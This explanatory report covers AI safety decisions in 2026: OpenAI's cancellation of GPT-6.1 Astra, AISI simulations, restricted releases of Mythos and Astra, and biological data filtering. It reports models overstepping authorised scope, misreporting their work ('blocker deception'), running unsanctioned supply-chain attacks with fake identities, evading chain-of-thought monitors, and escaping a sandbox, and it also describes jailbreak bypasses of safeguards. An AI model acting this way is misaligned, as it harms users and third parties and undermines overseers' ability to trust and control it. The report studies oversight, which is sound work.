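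The Journal broke the story on a Monday and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) takes its title from the company's explanation that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. According to Ray, Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

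The cancellation came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle (2026). A company looking for publicity would hardly have withdrawn its best model then, which is some reason to believe the safety explanation.

OpenAI published no figures with the announcement, so outsiders did not learn how often either model had failed, how many tasks the tests contained or what standard the model had to meet. A rise in failures from 1% to 2% and a rise from 1% to 20% would both count as doing worse. With 500 tasks per model, the smaller rise would be from five failures to ten, which could be chance.

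In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the released information "does not tell us how likely this particular model was to cause harm".

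OpenAI does not appear to have published the figures since. Its later safety documents are about other models. They include *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 26 October, which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

The first headlines also differed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggests a delay, while AFP reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Seven weeks later OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2, so the withdrawal of this version looks permanent.

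### The incidents of the summer

OpenAI had recent reasons to worry about overstepping. Its agents had carried out what Baronchelli called coordinated activity against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Then, between 25 and 28 July, agents exceeded their permitted limits during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

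OpenAI describes the test as a capture-the-flag exercise. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden item from the last one. Their instructions identified the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions, mostly in one sustained line of activity. The other two came from one of the 35 runs that involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

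The behaviour occurred in one run out of 35, or about 3%, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%. The incident proved that the behaviour could happen outside a thought experiment, but not how common it was.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the controls the company introduced after the Hugging Face incident and after it realised that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of its models and monitored every internal use of an Astra model with tools, alerting staff who could stop the work. It paused workloads that did not comply until they did. It also added "blocking" evaluations of alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer and users intend) before internal use. It restricted access at first, then made the models more widely available to staff as coding agents.

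So by September OpenAI had accepted that a bad alignment result could stop a model. Jain applied the same reasoning to the public release, telling the press that OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and "when we ship it to users".

### Abandoning a version without abandoning the capability

In the reported comments, Jain describes two bad results and a standard that the model missed, but does not claim that further training would have failed. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of the Journal's article, reports that OpenAI would investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and guardrails, and use the same base model for further research. Davis is the only source for the point about the base model, which remains unconfirmed. The later appearance of GPT-6.1 Terra does not confirm it, because two models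 with the same number need not share a base.

The claim is plausible, though. A base model is the result of pretraining alone, and a developer can post-train it many times with different examples, rewards and graders to produce different versions. If one version behaves badly, the developer can go back to the base model, or to a copy saved partway through, and try again. The developer loses the work that went into the bad version but keeps most of what the model can do.

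Training a new version may also take less work than repairing the old one. A commentary on the GPT-6 Astra card, *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, says that GPT-6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could largely train it within a week. If that is even roughly right, a new attempt would take only about a week of training. Fine-tuning a model to correct one fault can disturb other behaviour, and the developer has to repeat all its tests on the patched version anyway.

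There is a reason why persistence, overstepping and misreporting might get worse together, although OpenAI has not been reported as giving it. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a high score more common. Take a task that the agent cannot finish within the user's limits. If it stops to ask, it scores 0. If it oversteps and finishes, it scores 1 when the grader misses the violation and −*k* when the grader catches it, which happens with probability *q*. Overstepping then scores better on average whenever

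(1 − *q*) − *kq* > 0, which is the same as *q* < 1/(1 + *k*).

With a penalty of *k* = 4, training rewards overstepping unless the grader catches at least one violation in five. The agent's own report affects this catch rate, *q*, because a candid report makes a violation easy to catch. Training that penalises only the violations an agent admits therefore also rewards the agent for leaving violations out of its report.

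If this is what happened to GPT-6.1, better training could address it. OpenAI could reward well-timed questions, or have graders check the log of actions instead of relying on the agent's report. But a model rewarded too strongly for asking will keep interrupting its user, and OpenAI wanted the model to get better at working without interruption. OpenAI could measure this trade-off, and nothing public suggests that it found a workable balance impossible.

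OpenAI continued to pursue agents that work alone. On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, it added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card about "dots", a product that runs on that model and that OpenAI describes as always-on agents "built to handle everything". For a few weeks, users went without whatever the model's unreleased successor would have added. As with Twitter's cropping, a good substitute left users with little to lose from the withdrawal, and OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra without deciding whether anyone could repair it.

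### Better on OpenAI's tests, worse on the institute's

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 against its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and keeping to its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

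On the day of the GPT-6.1 cancellation, AISI published a very different comparison of the same two models, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI asked each model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. A tool called Petri used other language models to simulate the computers, websites and people the agent dealt with, so no action reached a real system. AISI ran the tests before Astra's public release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers are safeguards outside the model that block unsanctioned activity, so switching them off let AISI see what the model itself would attempt.

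A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs rely on, so malicious code spreads to everyone who installs it. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sol carried out a full supply-chain attack in 6.3% of runs, and that the older GPT-5.5 never did so on a smaller set of tests.

In a typical run, Astra chose an open-source project outside its task, wrote malicious code for it, and created fake identities to submit the code for human review. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first, or used other fake accounts to post supportive comments. In some runs, it argued against security reviews that had correctly found the problem.

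Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The simulation always replied with an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as permission, even after noting that no human had written it. Its stated reasons for attacking included that no rule forbade it and that no other route remained. A real supervisor might have refused, which would have prevented some of these attacks. But an agent working overnight may also get no answer, and a safe agent should then stop.

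The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other. OpenAI's tasks were mostly ordinary coding work inside the company, while AISI designed scenarios in which overstepping would help. Skill also matters, since a weaker model might try to attack a project and fail. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general, including steps such as creating a fake identity.

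AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. This could have raised the rate, since a model might think an attack is harmless in a simulation, or lowered it, since a model might behave better if it thinks someone could be watching. The 29.2% rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack a real project. The comparison with Sol is more useful because both models faced the same kind of simulation, though Astra may have been better at recognising it.

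OpenAI had already made its claims more cautious. On 9 September it revised the card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

### What happened when the limits were explicit

AISI then took the ten scenarios most likely to produce the behaviour and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if every run were independent.

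| Instructions to GPT-6 Astra | Runs with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, ten riskiest scenarios | 26 of 50 | 52% | 37% to 66% |
| Explicit scope, same scenarios | 4 of 49 | 8% | 2% to 20% |

The fall from 52% to 8% is much too large to be chance. If AISI picked the ten scenarios because of those same 26 attacks, the selection could explain part of the fall, since the worst results tend to look milder when someone repeats the test. But it could not plausibly explain all 44 points.

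The second rate is much less certain than the drop. Four attacks in 49 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 50 to one in five. Even this range may be too narrow, because the runs came from only ten scenarios, with about five runs each. If all four attacks happened in the same scenario, the result would be closer to one attack in ten independent runs, and the range would be 0.3% to 45%. Constantin's account of AISI's figures doesn't include how the four attacks were spread across scenarios.

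At 8% per run, ten such runs would have a 57% chance of including at least one full attack. These were the worst scenarios AISI had, with the classifiers off, so ordinary users would see far fewer attacks. Still, a vague instruction cannot explain the remaining four attacks. The explicit wording helped a great deal, but it is a safeguard outside the model and works only when someone remembers to write it and can foresee what to exclude.

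None of these results measure GPT-6.1, but they make it reasonable to ask whether OpenAI's scope test used vague or explicit limits. A model that fails only when the limits are vague needs a different remedy from one that ignores a clear prohibition. However, AISI tested a different model, which often asked permission, whereas Jain complained that GPT-6.1 didn't check back. Clearer limits also would not obviously fix the other regression, because an agent can know exactly what it was allowed to do and still give a false account of what it did.

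### A better score and the cause behind it

Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared "does not necessarily address the underlying issue", and said developers need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. So if OpenAI had kept GPT-6.1 and trained it on the two tests it failed, better scores on those tests would not have been enough evidence of a fix. Barez wanted OpenAI to investigate the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

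The table uses hypothetical rates to show why the same improvement can mean very different things. Before the extra training, the model oversteps in 30% of each kind of risky situation. The kinds that the original tests cover make up a fifth of the risky situations it meets in real use.

| What the extra training did | Original tests | New tests of other situations | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the cause | 1% | 1% | 1% |
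| Taught good behaviour only in the tested situations | 1% | 30% | 24% |
| Taught good behaviour only when a task looks like a test | 1% | 1% | 30% |

A developer who looks only at the original tests will see the same encouraging results in every row. New tests can reveal the second result if nobody used them or anything very similar in training. OpenAI's clarification about which tests it built after training is therefore more informative than another good score would have been. Astra's different results on OpenAI's and AISI's tests also fit the second row, though they could have other causes.

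New tests cannot expose the third result unless the model is unable to tell them from real use. Otherwise, a developer has to watch what the model does in real use. It could also study the model's internal workings to see whether the tendency remains, which is close to what Barez proposed. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra for signs of misalignment, but it reported in the same card that Astra had become harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's written reasoning (its chain of thought) was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. These were artificial tests, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. Even so, the results make monitoring less reliable as a way to check whether training removed the cause of the behavior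 or only hid it, a question that monitoring would otherwise be best suited to answer.

### What changed in GPT-6.2

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, covering GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional work, coding and computer use at lower cost. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High capability threshold for AI self-improvement.

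The alignment results were less encouraging. According to the card, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that measured work as an agent. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, an agent might repair a program, find that it can't run the tests, and report the repair without mentioning this, so the user would reasonably assume that the repair worked.

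OpenAI calls this fault "blocker deception". Its 7 October document on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, nine days after the cancellation, already included the test. The main findings that Mowshowitz relays give the direction of the change in GPT-6.2 but no rate, so readers can't judge from them how often users will encounter such omissions.

This makes the September decision harder to interpret. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra did, but then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also reported its work less completely than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. The two decisions can be consistent. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 did, or the new regression may be smaller. OpenAI may also have cancelled GPT-6.1 mainly for overstepping, and the similar agent results suggest it had brought that back under control.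 Alternatively, OpenAI may have lowered its standard for release. The failure rates for all three models on the same two tests would settle most of this.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it was being tested), and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz, who already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, argues that the two models' similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The evidence does not establish this, because a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it. But similar scores are weaker evidence of similar behaviour when one model recognises tests more often. Mowshowitz adds that monitors could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts if they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

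OpenAI also found that the new models were less resistant than before to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, then released them. Mowshowitz describes the jailbreak problem as partly mitigated. Fixing a regression and then releasing the model is the ordinary process, which OpenAI had chosen not to follow with GPT-6.1 Astra.

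Judging by what is public, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was sensible. Users most need an agent working alone to report honestly and stay within its authority, and the model had faults in both. GPT-6 Astra was also still available. After discarding the bad version, OpenAI produced one it could release, but that version did not clearly solve the reporting problem, so OpenAI has not shown that it found the cause.

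### Who should check the bar

Barez welcomed the cancellation but called for independent oversight, saying that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI for health at the University of Sheffield, wanted governments to set enforceable rules. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would expect a carmaker to sell. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision, but it also shows the lack of an outside safety standard for AI, since carmakers do not set the standard for brakes by themselves.

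The AISI results are a good argument for outside testing, because the developer's tests suggested that Astra stayed in scope better than Sol, and an independent test found the reverse in a setting that mattered. AISI tested the model before release but published this account 25 days after release. A reviewer who could publish only after release would not have helped decide whether to release GPT-6.1.

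An outside reviewer would need the number of tasks and failures for each model, the wording of the permissions, and a list of which tests the developer had used in training. The reviewer would also need tests the developer had never seen. Baronchelli's research gives a reason to test agents in groups too, because groups can behave in ways that tests of single agents do not predict. A small tendency to ignore limits could grow as agents interact. Barez thought it would also be difficult to keep reviewers independent, since the companies they assess could end up shaping the rules for their own benefit.

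## Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: limiting access to hacking ability

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its instructions and misreported its work. Almost six months earlier, Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that worked very well. It could find and exploit software flaws that people had missed for decades, and Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

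### Why repairing and attacking draw on the same skill

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner did not intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. To find a vulnerability, a model reads a program's code, guesses where it might mishandle unusual input, and runs the program to test the guess. Defenders and attackers both have to do this before they can write a repair or an exploit. Defenders also need some skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide what to repair first.

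*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anthropic did not set out to teach it to hack. According to the paper, the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

The ability to find flaws and the ability to develop exploits can still grow at different rates. Epoch AI, a research group, treats them as separate capabilities and concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in the second. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic looked but could rarely exploit them. A developer might therefore hope to train a model that is good at defense but poor at attack.

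Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that this would work, because it was less capable overall. Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could start from the public record of a flaw and the published code change and write an exploit without help, which puts everyone who has not yet installed the update at risk. In their announcements, neither company reports trying to weaken the harmful skill and measuring the effect on the useful one, so the claim that training cannot separate them is plausible but untested.

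Training a model to refuse hacking requests does not remove the skill, and it can also stop defenders from using the model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence. The models refused, and Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model instead, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*.

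### What the tests of Mythos Preview found

The sharpest comparison with Opus 4.6 used the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in one version, and Mozilla fixed them in the next. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes in the old version and had it try five times per group to turn them into an exploit. It succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts (72%), while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred. However, Anthropic notes in Mythos Preview's system card that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer.

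Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine over a network. The thousand runs that searched OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, which is probably the most worrying result for misuse.

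Anthropic's claim of thousands of serious flaws is partly an extrapolation. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The total is accurate only if the unchecked reports were as reliable.

Outside testers found limits to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It was the first model to complete a simulated company-network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the simulated networks had weak security and nobody defending them. The model failed on another simulation, of systems that control physical equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving fast. AISI also concluded that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself,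 according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

### Why Anthropic held the model back, and who received it

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to release models of this strength later, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that exploit development was one of the main reasons for the restriction. Anthropic was most concerned that the model could turn flaws into working parts of an attack and then combine those parts.

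Anthropic's formal rules on catastrophic risk did not require the restriction, as the company stated in a footnote to the system card. Anthropic chose it voluntarily and could relax it whenever its judgment changed.

The first recipients were 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It monitored their requests for misuse but did not block any, because blocking would have hindered the defensive work it wanted them to do.

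### From 50 organisations to the public

| Date in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends it to about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; organisations with Mythos Preview get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both new models for everyone |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public; some US organisations have Mythos 5 again |
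| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, without using the model directly |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

Anthropic changed its position quickly in June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, the company launched Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

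The two statements are compatible because the safeguards Anthropic launched on 9 June were strong but lacked the precision it had wanted on 2 June. Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that this would catch some harmless requests, but said that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the public release depended on restricting access to the hacking skill rather than training it away.

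Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had bypassed a safeguard and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models, including rivals' models, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. The bypass had therefore given the researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a stricter filter, which stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more ordinary coding work.

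Anthropic has since upgraded both lines. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the public has had Fable 5.1 since 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules, which also cover Mythos 5.2. The lowest level, for defensive work, is open to individuals with a paid plan who pass an identity check, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The middle level is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission, and allows up to 75 users. The highest level is for testing systems such as power grids, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application for this level with the US government.

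In six months Anthropic went from choosing about 50 organisations to considering almost any security professional who applies. It also stopped relying on the Mythos name to identify models with dangerous hacking ability. In October it described Claude Opus 5.5 as its most capable cyber model yet, and the programme also adjusts the safeguards on that model.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

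OpenAI did most of its preparation before launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert tests against a hardened browser and operating system, Astra built a complete attack that could take over a computer when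 the browser opened a file. OpenAI ran its published tests with the access it gives trusted defenders, so the scores don't measure what an ordinary user could get from the model.

OpenAI released Astra later than planned. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and did not restart its largest paused run until 28 August. A spokesperson told reporters that the launch had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

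OpenAI first gave full access to Astra's hacking abilities to a small group it called alpha testers. The group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, once it was confident that the model helped them without making misuse too easy.

OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, two days after announcing these limits. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI ships GPT-6 Astra* describes a rollout that began with vetted businesses in the Daybreak programme and then reached paying ChatGPT users. Anthropic had at first kept a whole model from the public, whereas OpenAI released Astra and restricted one of its abilities, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5.

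### What the remaining 8.5% means

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, and OpenAI credits new training techniques for the drop. OpenAI did not give the number of requests with these percentages, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.915^*n*, or 59% after ten attempts. For Sol, it would be over 99% after ten attempts. Astra's training would increase the average number of attempts needed about fivefold, from two or three to 12, but would not stop a patient attacker.

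Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the 8.5% is an average over many requests, and some may be much harder to get past the model than others. The table keeps the average at 8.5% and changes only how the successes are spread across requests.

| Assumption (invented) | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has an 8.5% chance each time | 8.5% | 36% | 59% | 99% |
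| Half of requests have a 17% chance, the rest none | 8.5% | 30% | 42% | 50% |
| 8.5% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In the last row, an attacker gains nothing by retrying, but testing each request once would give the same 91.5% refusal rate in every row. OpenAI could distinguish the cases by repeating each request many times and publishing how the results varied.

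Attackers also learn, so someone who changes approach after each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, and could succeed more often than any row in the table shows.

OpenAI's monitoring makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. It looks for misuse across a user's conversations, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. Suppose OpenAI has a 20% chance of closing the account after each refused attempt. An attacker with an 8.5% chance of success per attempt would then succeed before losing the account only 32% of the time, since 0.085 ÷ (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.2) = 0.32. Without monitoring, the same attacker would eventually succeed. But this protection depends on the checks that stop the attacker from opening another account.

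A real intrusion can also take many steps, and the model may refuse at any of them, so one answered request is not an attack. How much harm the 8.5% represents depends on what the model provided, which a refusal rate does not measure.

### The safeguards around the models

Both companies supplement their models' trained refusals with several external safeguards. The most important are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to let through only requests that look clearly safe, so they block many that are probably harmless. This margin makes small classifier mistakes less dangerous, but it is also why legitimate users complain.

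In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests tried to evade them. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch the attacker first. It also keeps records of all use for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

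A different safeguard gives people the results of the model's work without letting them direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's own code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask the model to write an exploit. This comes closer than refusal training to separating the useful ability from the harmful one, because the product restricts what the model works on and what it returns. The product doesn't help professionals who need the model for open-ended work, such as investigating an attack in progress.

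### Did defenders gain useful time?

The argument for restricted release is that defenders can repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic reported that by June, the early partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. In April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. By June, the company described checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term. A long list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous, because anyone who steals it can use the model's findings without having access to the model.

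It is also unclear how much of the defensive work needed the restricted model. CyberScoop reports that customers using Anthropic's scanning product with Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At that rate, patching 10,000 would take about 14 weeks. The comparison is rough, since companies can repair their own code faster than volunteers can repair widely shared software. But it suggests that more help with repairs might have protected people as much as a better tool for finding flaws. Anthropic moved toward providing such help in August, with $35 million in credits for open-source security.

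Restricting access to a capability delays attackers only until the least careful rival develops it too, so the head start defenders got from Mythos was always going to be short. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating only three months later. OpenAI also restricted access to its model's hacking ability, so defenders kept some of their advantage, but Anthropic could not have counted on that.

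On balance, the first restriction was justified. In April, Anthropic had a model that could give a novice a working exploit overnight, but did not yet have safeguards it trusted. Releasing the model publicly would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day, and cancelling it would have left defenders without its help. The evidence that the delay prevented attacks is much weaker, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without it.

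### Who gets access, and who can take it away

A restricted release lets the developer decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The first partners included large security companies, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which gained a tool that their smaller competitors lacked. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the protection more, but is less likely to get the developer's attention.

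Opening applications to individuals answers part of this objection, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning organisations down, including the legal environment they work in and the risk that someone could force them to share their access. These precautions are sensible, but they will exclude some honest defenders because of where they live. Defenders who do get in can still lose access, as they did in June when a single government order suspended Mythos 5 for everyone.

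Leaks become more likely as more organisations get access. If each of 200 organisations independently had a 1% chance of losing control of its access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 18%. Anthropic therefore requires security measures such as multi-factor login, and background checks at the two higher levels. A leak of access is much less serious than the theft of the model itself, because Anthropic can cut off stolen access once it notices. Anyone with a copy of the parameters could run the model without the safeguards, and the developer could not switch it off.

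Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for this, since a copied model might lack safeguards.

### The developer's own use

Limiting who can buy a model doesn't control what it does inside the company that made it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public knew about it. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandbox and send a message. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites.

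In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions also broke rules and appeared to hide it. If there were a million interactions a day, a rate just under this limit would mean almost ten cases daily. Anthropic reported no clear cases in the final version.

The Hugging Face attack did reach another company. It involved Sol and a second model, which OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had never released the second model to customers, but that did not protect Hugging Face from it. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened.

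OpenAI later built a test in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that training changed Astra's behaviour in this situation. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol, so OpenAI can't rely on that training alone when its own staff use the model, and it also isolates its training systems and monitors its agents.

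## Dangerous biological knowledge: experiments in removing a capability through training

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their models' hacking skills and reported no attempt to remove those skills through training. Since 2025, several teams have tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge by training models from scratch on data that excludes it. They measured what the models lost and, in most cases, tried to restore it. For safety, they used stand-ins, such as exam questions on related subjects, so their results concern knowledge that resembles the dangerous kind.

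### Refusing, erasing and never learning

Refusal training changes when a model answers but leaves its knowledge in place. Erasure, or unlearning, tries to remove the knowledge but tends only to hide it. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it, because models are not organised in a way that lets a developer cut out one subject.

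Exclusion means removing the dangerous text from the data before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take more work than recovering knowledge that is still in it. But a developer who chooses exclusion after pretraining has to pretrain a new model from scratch.

### What Deep Ignorance removed

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared excluding dangerous knowledge from the training data with erasing it afterwards. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology.

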